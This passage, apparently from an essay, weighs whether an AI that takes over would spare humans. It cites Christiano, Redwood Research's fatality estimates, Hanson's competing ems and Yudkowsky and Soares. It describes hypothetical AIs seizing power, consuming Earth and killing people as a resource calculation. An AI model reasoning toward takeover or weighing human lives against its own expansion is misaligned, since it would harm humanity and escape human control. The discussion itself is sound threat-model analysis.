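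Christiano replies differently in his comment on Soares. He guesses that killing humans would give an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a slight concern for humans could outweigh the gain. Keeping Earth livable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reaches a similar estimate but lists exceptions. An impatient AI might refuse to wait, and AIs racing one another might be unable to accept the delay.

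Both exceptions would apply to Hanson's em economy. If investments double every month, a payment that arrives in thirty months is worth only about a billionth as much as the same payment today. In business decisions, ems would therefore give almost no weight to energy they could collect only several years later, and a lot of weight to a farm they could cover with panels this week. A city that waited a month out of concern for its neighbours would fall to half the size of a rival that didn't. A rule that bound every city equally would remove that disadvantage. Without such a rule, human land might be safer beside a single patient AI with a little goodwill than beside many competing ems.

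Yudkowsky and Soares are not convinced that a little goodwill is likely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if we rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume Earth for resources. If hostile or indifferent AI takes over, Redwood Research puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die on average. These are personal estimates of deaths, not of what would happen to land. Sheltering people would take fewer resources than preserving the planet, so an AI with only slight concern for humans might keep them alive indoors while its factories boiled the oceans.
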